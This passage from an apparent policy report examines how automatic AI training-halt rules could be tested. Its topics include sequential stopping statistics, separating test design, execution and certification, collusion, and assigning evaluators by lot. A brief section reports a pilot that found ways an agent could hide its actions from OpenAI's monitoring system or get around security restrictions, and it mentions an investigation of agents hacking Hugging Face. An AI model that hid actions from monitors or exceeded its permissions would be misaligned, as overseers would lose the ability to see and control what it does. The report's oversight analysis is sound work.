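The higher bar only slightly lowers the chance of passing when the search finds a large improvement. A model that a harness raises to a 60% success rate will pass a single confirmation test 96% of the time, compared with 98% under the lower bar. The difference is larger near the threshold, where a model with a true rate of exactly 50% would pass 38% of the time instead of 54%. These calculations treat all 100 attempts as independent, but five attempts at the same network are not, so the real risk of a false halt would be somewhat higher.

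### What clinical trials do about repeated looks

Searchers could also gain an advantage within a single confirmation test by watching the score and stopping when it looked right. With the same 40% model, a tester who checked after the first 20 attempts and halted training if at least 10 had succeeded would make a mistake 24% of the time from that check alone.

Medical researchers face this problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often researchers would wrongly find a difference between two equally good treatments if they applied the usual 5% significance test at each look. The rate is 5% with one look, 14% with five and 19% with ten. If they kept looking forever, they would be certain to find a difference eventually. Five tests on separate data would give a higher rate than five looks,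 23%, because each look includes the data from the previous ones.

Pocock proposed fixing the number of looks at the data in advance and using a stricter significance test at each one, which statisticians call a group-sequential design. With five looks, each test has to use a 1.58% level to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. He applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last look, tumours had shrunk in 34% of patients on one combination and 53% on the other. That difference passed the ordinary 5% test but not the stricter one, so he called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

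Later methods allow more flexibility about when the looks happen. In alpha spending, researchers choose the total risk of a false positive (alpha) and a formula for how much of it they may have used up at each stage. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives one formula that behaves roughly like Pocock's method:

risk used so far = α × ln(1 + (e − 1) × t)

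Here t is the share of the planned data collected so far. Another common formula, named after O'Brien and Fleming, leaves nearly all of the risk for the end. The table applies both formulas to a confirmation test of 100 attempts, with a look after every 20 and a total risk of 5%.

| Attempts completed | Risk used, Pocock-like | Risk used, O'Brien–Fleming-like |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5% | 0.001% |
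| 40 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 60 | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 80 | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 5% | 5% |

The tester would need 14 successes out of 20 to stop testing the 40% model at the first look under the Pocock-like formula, and 18 under the other. If a crash interrupted the test after 23 attempts, the tester could put 0.23 into the formula and carry on. The guarantee holds only if the timing of the looks doesn't depend on the results, so the tester can't add a look just because the score is high.

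*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian stroke trial that used alpha spending. The researchers planned for 690 patients, with a first analysis after a quarter of them. That analysis favoured the treatment with a p-value of 0.004, below the preset limit of 0.0125, and they stopped recruiting. But Ciolino and colleagues advise the boards that oversee trials to treat such limits as guidelines and weigh them with everything else they know. An automatic halt rule would make the limit binding, with no board to notice other problems.

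Bayesian methods, which update an estimate as data arrive, offer an alternative. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that ends an AI evaluation once the estimate is precise enough, whatever the score. According to the paper, the estimate remains valid under any stopping rule, but choosing tasks in response to earlier results may undermine the decision to stop. The method might therefore suit a confirmation test on randomly drawn networks, but it would be much harder to apply to the open search.

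### When the test can't settle the question

Any limit on attempts means that some tests will end without a clear answer, but having no limit can be worse. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* describes a method from the 1940s in which testing continues until the evidence favours one of two hypotheses. If the truth lies between them, testing may never end.

Under METR's 2024 protocol, if a developer's case depends on 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, but the 95% range includes the threshold, the developer must either run all the tasks again, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. The model that scored 46 out of 100 would therefore count as above, because its range extends past 50%. To bring the top of the range below 50% with the same success rate, the developer would need about 600 attempts, and somewhat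 more with the correction.

Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would go further. It would stop development if outside experts found a developer's assumptions unjustified, or if the developer failed to list them. Adequate elicitation is one of these assumptions, and for high-risk systems the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify full elicitation of autonomous abilities, so a strict application would halt any system that might pose risks from those abilities, whatever its score. People who think such systems are too dangerous to build without proof of safety will welcome this, while others will see it as a general ban in the form of a testing requirement.

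In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) discuss independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed outside bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. They propose that an IVO's report should separate what passed, what failed and what nobody could assess because information was missing. A well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence" would count as a valid outcome, so that a company can't influence the assessment by withholding access. But the IVO would only report what evidence is missing, and would not decide by itself which risks call for regulators to step in.

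Under an automatic halt rule, someone has to decide beforehand whether "insufficient evidence" stops training. If it doesn't, the developer gains by obstructing the test, but if it always does, an evaluator can stop a company by doing a poor job. The rule could depend on the cause. If the developer had withheld something the plan required, training would stop until the developer handed it over. If the test itself broke, training would wait, and the evaluator would have a deadline to rerun the test. If the evidence remained unclear after the permitted attempts, the model would count as over the threshold, as in METR's protocol.

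Sorting the causes takes judgement, because a developer can describe a refusal as a technical fault. Kalkar and colleagues would have an impartial arbitration authority settle disputes over access, and its decisions would be final. The company could propose other evidence, but the authority would decide whether it was good enough.

### Who decides that the effort was enough

The developer benefits if the search stops early, and the searchers would be judging their own work. Barnett and Thiergart's outside experts have neither problem, but they need a standard to apply. They could use the one in METR's protocol, which is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the test tasks.

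After the searchers finish, a regulator could test whether they did enough by giving a different team two weeks, the same token budget and the practice networks. If the second team raised the model's score by more than a set margin, the search would reopen. The margin has to be larger than the difference between identical runs, which Liu and Han say can reach 6 points even on a benchmark of 500 tasks. They calculate that with only 45 tasks, a researcher would detect a true difference of a dozen points about half the time, so the practice set needs to be large.

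This leaves the expert panel with less to decide, but whoever writes the rule must choose the two weeks, the margin and the second team. The second team could also run out of time while the score is still rising, as it was at 100 million tokens in the British test. OpenAI's playbook says a report should then describe the score as only a lower bound on what the model can do. A halt rule could treat a still-rising score like any other unclear result and count the model as over the threshold, which would give the developer a reason to pay for more testing.

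## Splitting test design, execution and certification among separate bodies

Separation of duties divides a task so that no one person or body can complete it alone. A registered plan, a secret pool of tasks and a second team of searchers all rely on different people doing different jobs. If one organisation writes the plan, runs the attempts and signs the certificate, the person who should catch its mistakes also works for it.

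Bookkeepers separated duties long before computers. Clark and Wilson (1987) brought the practice into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, using the example of a company that buys goods. One employee authorises the order, another records the delivery, another records the invoice and another approves the payment. An employee who did all four jobs could order from an invented company, confirm a delivery that never arrived and pay themselves, and the books would still balance. When the jobs are split among four people, they would have to collude to commit this fraud.

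Clark and Wilson's basic rule is that anyone who creates or certifies a procedure for changing a company's data may not run it. Under a halt rule, the body that designs the network test would not run it on a model, and a third body would certify the result. Clark and Wilson conceded that this separation fails when employees collude. They suggested choosing the people for a task at random, so that conspirators can't count on working together.

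Separation of duties is easy to confuse with independence from the developer. A developer could hire one outside organisation to design, run and certify a test, which would make the tester independent but leave all three duties with one body. Splitting the work among three of the developer's own departments would separate the duties, but all three departments would answer to the same chief executive.

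In duplicate testing, two bodies each do the whole job. Disagreement between them reveals a problem, but the rule has to specify which result counts. An appeal happens only after the verdict, and only if somebody objects. A developer whose training run has stopped will object, but hardly anyone who knows enough to challenge a certificate of "not reached" has a reason to do so. Appeals would therefore correct mistaken halts but miss most mistaken clearances.

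### When colluding gets harder

Tirole (1985) argued in the working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that private deals between supervisors and the people they supervise can greatly reduce both the supervisors' effort and what they report to their superiors.

Suppose a halt would cost a developer $100 million and an evaluator holds the log that would trigger it. The developer would gain by paying the evaluator anything less than that to stay silent. A regulator relying on rewards alone would have to pay about as much for an honest report, and no regulator will do that. The developer could offer a good job instead of cash, which would work as well.

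The regulator can instead make the deal harder to strike. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled self-interested regulators and found that splitting tasks and information among several of them can reduce their scope for harmful deals. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, explain that this separation leaves each side of a deal with incomplete information. A developer trying to buy one regulator's silence must guess what that regulator knows, so it will sometimes offer too little and the deal will fail.

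Hiriart and colleagues describe another way that separating duties can limit bribery. Their model has a firm that may cause an accident, an inspector who may visit beforehand and an investigator who may come afterwards. They assume that large bribes are disproportionately hard to hide. If hiding a payment of b million costs b² million, one payment of 4 million costs 16 million to hide, while four payments of 1 million cost 4 million in total. A single agency that both inspects and investigates gives the firm many occasions to pay, so the firm can split the bribe into small payments. With separate bodies, the inspector can safely take money only when no later investigation could uncover it, so the firm has fewer occasions to pay and must make larger payments.

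Under a halt rule, the body that certifies the result could act as the investigator, provided it can reread the evaluator's logs. Canada made a similar change in aviation when it gave crash investigations to an independent board. Until then, its transport department had investigated crashes while also setting safety standards, licensing airlines and running airports. The US Department of Energy did the opposite when it merged its offices for safety guidance and safety oversight. Hiriart and colleagues doubt, based on their results, that this merger was wise.

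These are theoretical results, and others point the opposite way. Hiriart and colleagues cite Shleifer and Vishny's finding that when several officials control the same firm, each may demand a bribe, which leads to more bribery than under a single official. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) found that dividing authority between two regulators reduced the advantage a firm gets from its private information but also made the outcome less efficient.

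Separating these duties helps least when an evaluator agrees not to look hard for a capability. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found from an agreement to stop supervising. They extend Tirole's model and conclude that an employer can ignore the second kind if supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up. But elicitation is often expensive, and nobody knows beforehand whether it will find anything. A certifier could find an invented score in the records, but if the evaluator made only a half-hearted attempt, the logs would be accurate records of the model's failures.

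### Three bodies, each corrupt one time in ten

Suppose a single organisation that designs, runs and certifies a test has a 10% chance of being willing to distort it in the developer's favour, and could do so at any stage. If three bodies split the work, and each has the same 10% chance independently of the others, the chance that all three are willing is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 27%. Splitting the work therefore makes a distortion that requires all three bodies a hundred times less likely, but makes one that any single body can cause almost three times more likely.

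The table sorts the choices in the network test accordingly. It assumes that the test software sends complete logs straight to the certifier.

| Distortion | Who starts it | Who else must go along |
|---|---|---|
| Running a different test from the registered one | Evaluator | Designer and certifier |
| Dropping solved tasks as "faulty" | Evaluator | Designer, who built them, and certifier |
| Inventing a score | Evaluator | Certifier |
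| Reporting the lowest of three runs | Evaluator | Certifier |
| Choosing unsuitable tasks | Designer | Nobody |
| Specifying a weak harness or a small budget | Designer | Nobody |
| Making a poor search for better methods | Evaluator | Nobody |
| Wording an unclear result as "not reached" | Certifier | Nobody, unless the scores are public |

If the evaluator decides which logs to pass on, it can do everything in the top half of the table without help from the other two organisations, so splitting the work adds hardly any protection.

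A rule can move a distortion up the table. For example, the higher of two harness scores could count, as suggested earlier, with the designer specifying one harness and the evaluator choosing the other. A weak harness would then get a model through only if both bodies were willing to use one, which has a 1% chance instead of 10%. The rule would also let either body halt a company it disliked, but that is harder to do dishonestly. A tester can easily hide an ability by not trying, but can't easily make a model show an ability it lacks, as long as someone checks the successes for cheating.

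The 0.1% figure assumes that the three bodies are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a common pressure, such as a government's fear of falling behind a rival, sways all three at once. Suppose also that each body can be corrupted for its own reasons, often enough to keep its overall chance of being willing at 10%. The chance that at least one is willing then falls from 27% to 19%, but the chance that all three are willing rises from 0.1% to about 5%, which is half the chance for a single body rather than a hundredth of it.

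### Exams marked by the students' own teachers

New York State's Regents exams show how much it can matter who marks papers near a threshold. High-school students must pass several of these exams to graduate, usually with a score of at least 65 out of 100. The state wrote the questions and the marking guides, but for many years teachers at the student's own school marked the answers. In mathematics and science, the rules also required a second marking for papers that fell just short of a pass.

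Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined the scores of New York City students. If markers had been impartial, the number of students at each score should have changed smoothly from one score to the next. Instead, unusually few students scored just below the pass mark of 65, and far too many scored 65 or slightly above. The researchers estimated the smooth curve from scores further from the pass mark and concluded that between 2004 and 2010 teachers had raised around 40% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short.

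Dee and colleagues think that most teachers wanted to spare students they knew from failing by a point or two. The teachers did not seem to be protecting their own careers, since the clustering didn't depend much on the rewards and penalties that schools faced for their results. Essays and other open answers made it easy to help students, because a marker can usually find one more point in an essay without doing anything that looks like fraud.

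After newspapers reported the pattern in 2011, the state stopped marking near misses a second time, and the clustering shrank sharply. New York City then tried having teachers from other schools mark the papers and later required this citywide, after which the clustering disappeared.

Dee and colleagues used the reforms to estimate the effect of the extra points. A raised score made a student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 percentage points less likely to take advanced courses. They think a pass kept weaker students from dropping out, but let stronger students move on without learning the subject well.

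The order of the reforms matters for a halt rule. The first reform, ending the second marking, was a change to the written procedure, not a separation of duties. The old procedure had given markers another look only at papers where it could raise the result to a pass. A halt rule that allowed reruns only when a model scored just above the threshold would have the same flaw in reverse. Separation then removed the remaining score inflation, because a marker at another school neither knew the student nor answered to the same head teacher.

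The comparison isn't exact. Thousands of students take each exam, so a dent in the curve shows up quickly, while a threshold tester may produce ten scores in a year. Marking an exam also requires much less initiative than eliciting a model's best performance. But the teachers' motive is probably common among AI evaluators too, many of whom know and like the people whose work they would stop.

Moving the marking did not limit the power of the people who set the exam. In June 2003, before any of these reforms, so many students failed the state's Math A exam that officials set aside the results of older students and later adjusted the scoring. The people responsible for the exam, not the markers, had made it too hard, and only they could fix it.

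### Working systems and the choices they leave open

The inspection system under the Chemical Weapons Convention separates more jobs than most. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) take samples, and at least two designated laboratories analyse them. The laboratories must keep passing proficiency tests to keep their designation, and they receive control samples along with the real ones, so an invented result would probably stand out. Governments then decide what to do. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the laboratories confirmed the British identification of the poison, and the OPCW's published summary didn't name a culprit.

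The decisions at the start and end of this chain remain political. Any member state may demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but no state is known to have done so. Governments have also argued for years over who should assign blame. OPCW investigators attributed the April 2018 chlorine attack in Douma, Syria, to the Syrian air force only in January 2023. In AI testing, a fixed schedule of checkpoints would remove the need for somebody to demand a test, and an automatic halt rule would remove the argument at the end.

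In security certification, the maker of a product such as a smart card or an operating system picks an accredited laboratory to test it, and a public body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Many countries recognise one another's certificates under a shared standard, the Common Criteria. The maker normally also writes the document stating which threats the product has to withstand. In 2002, Windows 2000 earned a fairly high rating against requirements that assumed a "non-hostile" community of users, so its certificate was accurate but did not show that it could withstand a serious attack.

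In large drug trials, a data monitoring committee of outside experts sees the results as they accumulate, while the company and the doctors who treat the patients usually don't. The committee recommends whether to continue, and the company decides. The company also normally writes the public announcement, which the committee can't control but may be able to contradict. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring committee complained to the company and to a US government health institute that the figures were out of date, and the institute made the complaint public by the next day. AstraZeneca published a fuller analysis that week, which put the effectiveness at 76%.

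Physicists sometimes use blind analysis, in which the people analysing a measurement do not know one number needed to calculate its result. At the American laboratory Fermilab, a team measuring the magnetism of muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron, used a clock that ran at a slightly altered rate. Only two people outside the team knew the exact rate. The team made all its analytical choices without being able to tell whether the result agreed with theory, and learned the rate only in 2021. Blind analysis prevents people from steering towards the answer they want, but it can't correct an unintentional error in the apparatus.

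A halt test can borrow only part of this, because anyone who reads the logs of a network attack can see whether the model got in. But the body that draws up the schedule could hand over several unlabelled checkpoints together, some from an older model. The people who rule on faulty tasks and doubtful successes would then be less sure which ruling would stop a training run.

Physicists have also tested their whole process at once. In 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations, which search for gravitational waves, secretly arranged for a false signal to appear in the detectors. Their colleagues spent about six months analysing it and prepared a paper before learning that it was a drill. Kalkar and colleagues recommend mixing similar proficiency tests into AI evaluators' routine work, so that the evaluators don't know which cases are simulated. A regulator could include a model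 with a known hidden ability, like those researchers have built to study elicitation. This is one of the few checks that could show whether evaluators had made too little effort to draw out a model's abilities.

### How AI proposals divide the work

AI testers already often run tests that other people designed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a guide for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of state bodies in nine countries and the European Union, and doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results. Running an existing test still involves a lot of discretion. The guide lists decisions about which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the answers, and it tells evaluators to document every revision. Giving the evaluator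 somebody else's benchmark therefore separates design from execution only if the designer also settles these details.

Kalkar and colleagues offer the most complete division of labour, under four principles:

1. An evaluator's findings are evidence. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what follows from them.
2. Those who set the rules don't apply them. Lawmakers decide which risks need testing, standards bodies define what evaluators test against, and neither runs any tests.
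3. Those who apply the rules don't police themselves. An oversight body licenses the independent verification organisations (IVOs), reviews their work and penalises poor work, while other bodies certify individual evaluators and settle disputes.
4. Those who pay for evaluations don't control them.

The first principle conflicts with an automatic halt rule. Kalkar and colleagues want somebody to weigh each finding before it has consequences, and they would tie it to a particular version of a system in a particular use. Under a halt rule, the finding would in effect be the verdict, because the legislature would already have decided what follows from it. The two ideas can coexist if the certifier rules only on whether the test followed the plan and what it measured. But the evaluator's mistakes would then matter more, because no regulator would weigh the report before the halt took effect.

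The scheme also leaves much of the test design with the body that runs the test. The standards body would define approved methods and acceptable ways to treat uncertainty. Within those limits, the IVO would write a plan that names the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needs, and record it before testing begins. For the network test, the IVO would probably choose the harness. The oversight body would judge whether the IVO's requests for information were proportionate, and would later inspect a sample of finished work. It could accept the work, ask for corrections or find it materially deficient, in which case the IVO might have to redo the analysis at its own expense.

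Brundage and colleagues would concentrate more power in the auditors, who would define the metrics and criteria themselves instead of checking a company against measures it had picked. They also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. It could withdraw auditors' accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the highest, the auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

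Both proposals guard against an evaluator who works for the developer's benefit. Kalkar and colleagues worry more about evaluators' power to decide which risks count, while Brundage and colleagues worry more about companies choosing convenient tests. Under an automatic rule, an auditor who defines the metric, measures it and reports the result would make most of the choices in the table. The board above would see only some of those choices, probably after training had stopped or continued.

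American state laws mostly regulate who may call themselves an evaluator. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Designation is set for 2028, and no company has to use an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut will try out up to five IVOs, and companies they verify can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits.

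Only the Illinois law, SB 315, requires companies to accept an audit. Its annual audits start in 2028, and the auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer. Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that designates the auditors. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, the law calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include publishing a safety framework. An auditor might therefore confirm that a company had followed its own framework without running any capability tests.

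These laws separate the evaluator from the developer to some extent, but none of them has one outside body design the test and another run it. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would go a little further. IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers every six months, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop evaluation standards. But the center is part of the Commerce Department, so the same department would license the evaluators and oversee the body that writes their standards.

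### Outside testers without control of the report

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tried out an embedded evaluation at OpenAI, each sending one researcher to the company's premises. CNA reported in October that the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, were escorted, and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. METR describes the exercise as stress-testing the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents for misbehaviour.

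The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One would have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring, and another might have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions and act with all their user's permissions. Outsiders testing a checkpoint remotely probably wouldn't have found these.

METR and Redwood did the testing, but OpenAI kept some control over what the public learned. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave the company the right to redact sensitive information. They couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, so only the company had confirmed them.

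This pilot wasn't a capability test, and caution is reasonable in a pilot. METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future. But the terms were narrower than in an earlier investigation of how OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers of that report could at least tell whether the redactions affected the findings.

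Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control, that the developer have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and that the evaluator routinely state whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. For a halt rule, the simplest protection is to send the score and complete logs to the certifying body and the developer at the same time. The developer could then argue over what the public sees without delaying the halt.

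### What the split costs

Each extra body adds a handover at which a task can be missed. In the earlier example, a bug made the hidden files on three of the twenty networks unreachable. With three bodies, the designer might supply networks that worked when it built them, the evaluator might run them exactly as the plan required, and the certifier might correctly compare 46% with 50%. All three would have done their jobs, and each could blame another when the error came out. Kalkar and colleagues allow several organisations to share an evaluation but require one lead organisation to remain accountable. The plan should therefore name the body that checks the known solutions on the morning of the test.

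Splitting these duties among separate bodies also takes time. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and the evaluator gets a checkpoint every ten days. If running the test takes five days, reviewing the logs four and certifying the result three, the certificate arrives two days after the next checkpoint. If training continues in the meantime, any halt comes late, and if it pauses at each of the ten checkpoints, the run takes more than twice as long. The bodies could work partly in parallel, with the certifier reading logs as they arrive, but some delay will remain. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading laboratories release a new model about every two months.

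There may also be too few qualified people to fill three separate bodies. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the AI companies, and they warn that this shared background could create an ideological "monoculture". METR, for example, has published a model protocol for capability tests, tested OpenAI's models, worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. None of this is improper, and METR is unusually frank about the limits of its reports. Still, if a few organisations supply the designers, evaluators and certifiers, the three bodies will tend to share blind spots, and the independence behind the 0.1% figure will be mostly formal. Most of the institutions in Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, including the oversight body, don't exist yet.

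Splitting these jobs shifts the most power to whoever writes the test specification, because the evaluator must follow it and the certifier only checks that the evaluator did. A designer who specifies too few actions or too small a budget weakens every test that uses the specification, possibly for years, whereas an evaluator who cuts corners spoils one test. Companies have strong reasons to take part in the drafting.

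Kalkar and colleagues would have separate validation institutions study whether the designer's methods measure what they are supposed to measure. A regulator could also pay a team that had no part in drafting the test specification to look for a model that scores below the threshold under it but has clearly shown the dangerous ability elsewhere. If the team found one, the regulator would suspend the specification until somebody other than its drafters had approved a repair. Training would have to wait in the meantime, because otherwise the developer would gain from every flaw in the test.

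## Assigning evaluators by lot

Even when three bodies split a test, the evaluator alone decides how hard to search for a model's abilities. If the developer chooses who gets the next contract, the evaluator has a reason not to search very hard. Random assignment weakens that reason. A pool of qualified evaluators exists before the test, and a chance event that neither side controls, such as a state lottery draw, determines which one runs it.

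Rotation, unlike assignment by lot, has evaluators take turns or leave a client after a fixed number of years. It prevents a developer from keeping a friendly evaluator forever, but when evaluators take turns, the developer can see who is next and time its tests accordingly. If the rule only limits the length of service, the developer also picks the successor. In competitive selection, an official compares bids and chooses the best one, which rewards skill but gives the official much discretion. Random re-inspection uses a lottery to decide which finished tests a second team will repeat, but it does not determine who runs the original tests.

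The lottery matters most after an unwelcome result. Suppose five evaluators share ten tests a year. If the developer assigns the tests, an evaluator known for triggering halts may get none. Under a lottery, each evaluator can expect two on average, whatever it reported last time, so the developer can't use the next contract as a reward or a threat. The developer can still offer money or a job, but it won't know whom to approach until the draw.

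### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. An auditor measured pollution in three seasons and reported the readings to the factory and the state regulator, which could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

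The rules already had safeguards that limited an audit team to 15 factories a year and an audit firm to three consecutive years with the same client. The regulator could also decertify a firm for inaccurate reports. Yet factories said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost around 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some readings.

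The experiment covered all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that owed the regulator an audit. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed several things at once:

1. A lottery picked each factory's auditor, and the factory had to accept the result.
2. A central fund paid the auditor.
3. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
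4. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
5. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old rules, so that the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did.

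Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups during the same season, and they reported more pollution at the factories that had drawn them by lot than at those that had hired them. The drop is therefore unlikely to have come only from the new rules attracting more honest audit firms. Some false reporting remained, since auditors still put 39% of factories in the narrow band for particles, while the engineers found 14% there.

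Factories under the new rules also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the others about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

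Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules together and had too few factories to test them separately, so the experiment doesn't show what the lottery did by itself. They have weaker evidence about other rules. Reported pollution jumped when they began paying auditors for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that the money had its own effect. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated also became more accurate at factories under the old rules.

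They also explain why the parts probably need one another. If the factory and an assigned auditor negotiate the fee, the auditor can charge whatever the factory would pay to avoid a bad report. If the fee is fixed but too low, the auditor can't afford to do the work. If the fee is generous but nobody re-checks the work, the auditor can keep the money and invent the readings. If there are re-checks but no lottery, auditors who want repeat business still benefit from a reputation for leniency. A law that copied only the lottery would rely on a part of the package that nobody has tested alone.

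Re-checks would work better in one respect for AI models than for factories, because a saved checkpoint, unlike a factory's smoke, doesn't change between the two tests. If each test had a 20% chance of being re-checked, an evaluator who falsified all ten tests in a training run would have an 89% chance of facing at least one re-check. But a second team that repeated the registered test exactly would also repeat its weaknesses, so it would need the same freedom as the second search team described earlier.

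### The assignment board for credit ratings

The United States nearly stopped banks from choosing who rated their securities. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they sold. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency would go to another that would give it. Securities backed by risky mortgages carried top ratings until the housing market collapsed.

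In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board made up mostly of investors. The board would have assigned a credit rating agency to give each new structured security (one built from bundled loans) its first rating, and could have used a lottery or a rotation to do so. Issuers could have bought further ratings from agencies of their choice.

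The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, weakened the plan by requiring the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study it first, then introduce the Senate's system unless the agency found that an alternative would serve investors better. SEC staff published their study in December 2012 and recommended a public round table. The Commission held one the following May but never introduced an assignment system.

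Opponents had argued that investors might think the government endorsed an assigned rating, just when Congress wanted them to rely less on ratings, and that agencies with a guaranteed share of the work would have less reason to improve. They had also objected that the board would have to judge which agencies were accurate, which is hard to do until many loans have gone bad, and that its members might have interests in the outcome. The SEC had meanwhile chosen a milder remedy, which required issuers to share their data with agencies they hadn't hired so that those agencies could publish competing ratings.

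The worry about government endorsement matters less for a halt rule, because an official certifies the result anyway. The objection about quality is more serious, because a lottery gives an evaluator who finds hidden abilities no more assignments than one who rarely looks for them. The milder remedy would also work poorly here, since a rival evaluator would need access to an unfinished model to publish a competing score. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

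### The luck of the draw

Courts have long assigned cases at random, but the results still depend heavily on who hears them. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that a Colombian asylum applicant at the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Random assignment kept applicants from choosing their judge, but it did not reduce the differences between judges.

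The examiner a patent application happens to get can affect a start-up's growth for years. *What Is a Patent Worth?* (Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, 2020) treated the assignment of American patent applications to examiners as roughly random. Some examiners grant far more patents than others, and start-ups that won their first patent because they drew a lenient examiner had on average 55% higher employment growth five years later. *Patent Examiner Specialization* (Righi and Simcoe, 2019) found that many examiners concentrate on particular technologies, so the assignment is less random than it looks. AI evaluators specialise too, and a lottery that assigned a biology test to a team of network experts would produce a poor test.

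In the running example, training halts if the model solves at least 10 of 20 networks. Suppose that five evaluators qualify to run the test. Three use an ordinary harness, in which the model succeeds 45% of the time, so their test halts training 41% of the time. The other two build a better harness, which raises the success rate to 60% and the chance of a halt to 87%. A developer that can choose will hire one of the first three. A lottery halts training with a probability of

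(3 × 41% + 2 × 87%) ÷ 5 = 59%

The lottery takes the choice away from the developer, but the evaluators differ as much as before. If two companies with identical models each draw an evaluator, 48% of the time one will get an ordinary harness and the other a better one. The company that has to stop would have reason to complain, though it couldn't claim that anyone had picked the evaluator to hurt it.

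### Drawing more than one evaluator

A regulator can reduce the role of luck by drawing several evaluators for the same checkpoint, but it then needs a rule for combining their results. The table compares some possible rules. The last column describes a different model, which succeeds 40% of the time whichever evaluator tests it, so halting its training would be a mistake.

| How the rule works | Average chance of a halt | Chance if only ordinary evaluators come up | Chance of mistakenly halting the 40% model |
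|---|---|---|---|
| Developer picks one evaluator | 41% | 41% | 24% |
| Lottery picks one | 59% | 41% | 24% |
| Lottery picks two, higher score counts | 85% | 65% | 43% |
| Lottery picks three, highest score counts | 95% | 79% | 57% |
| Lottery picks three, majority decides | 65% | 36% | 15% |

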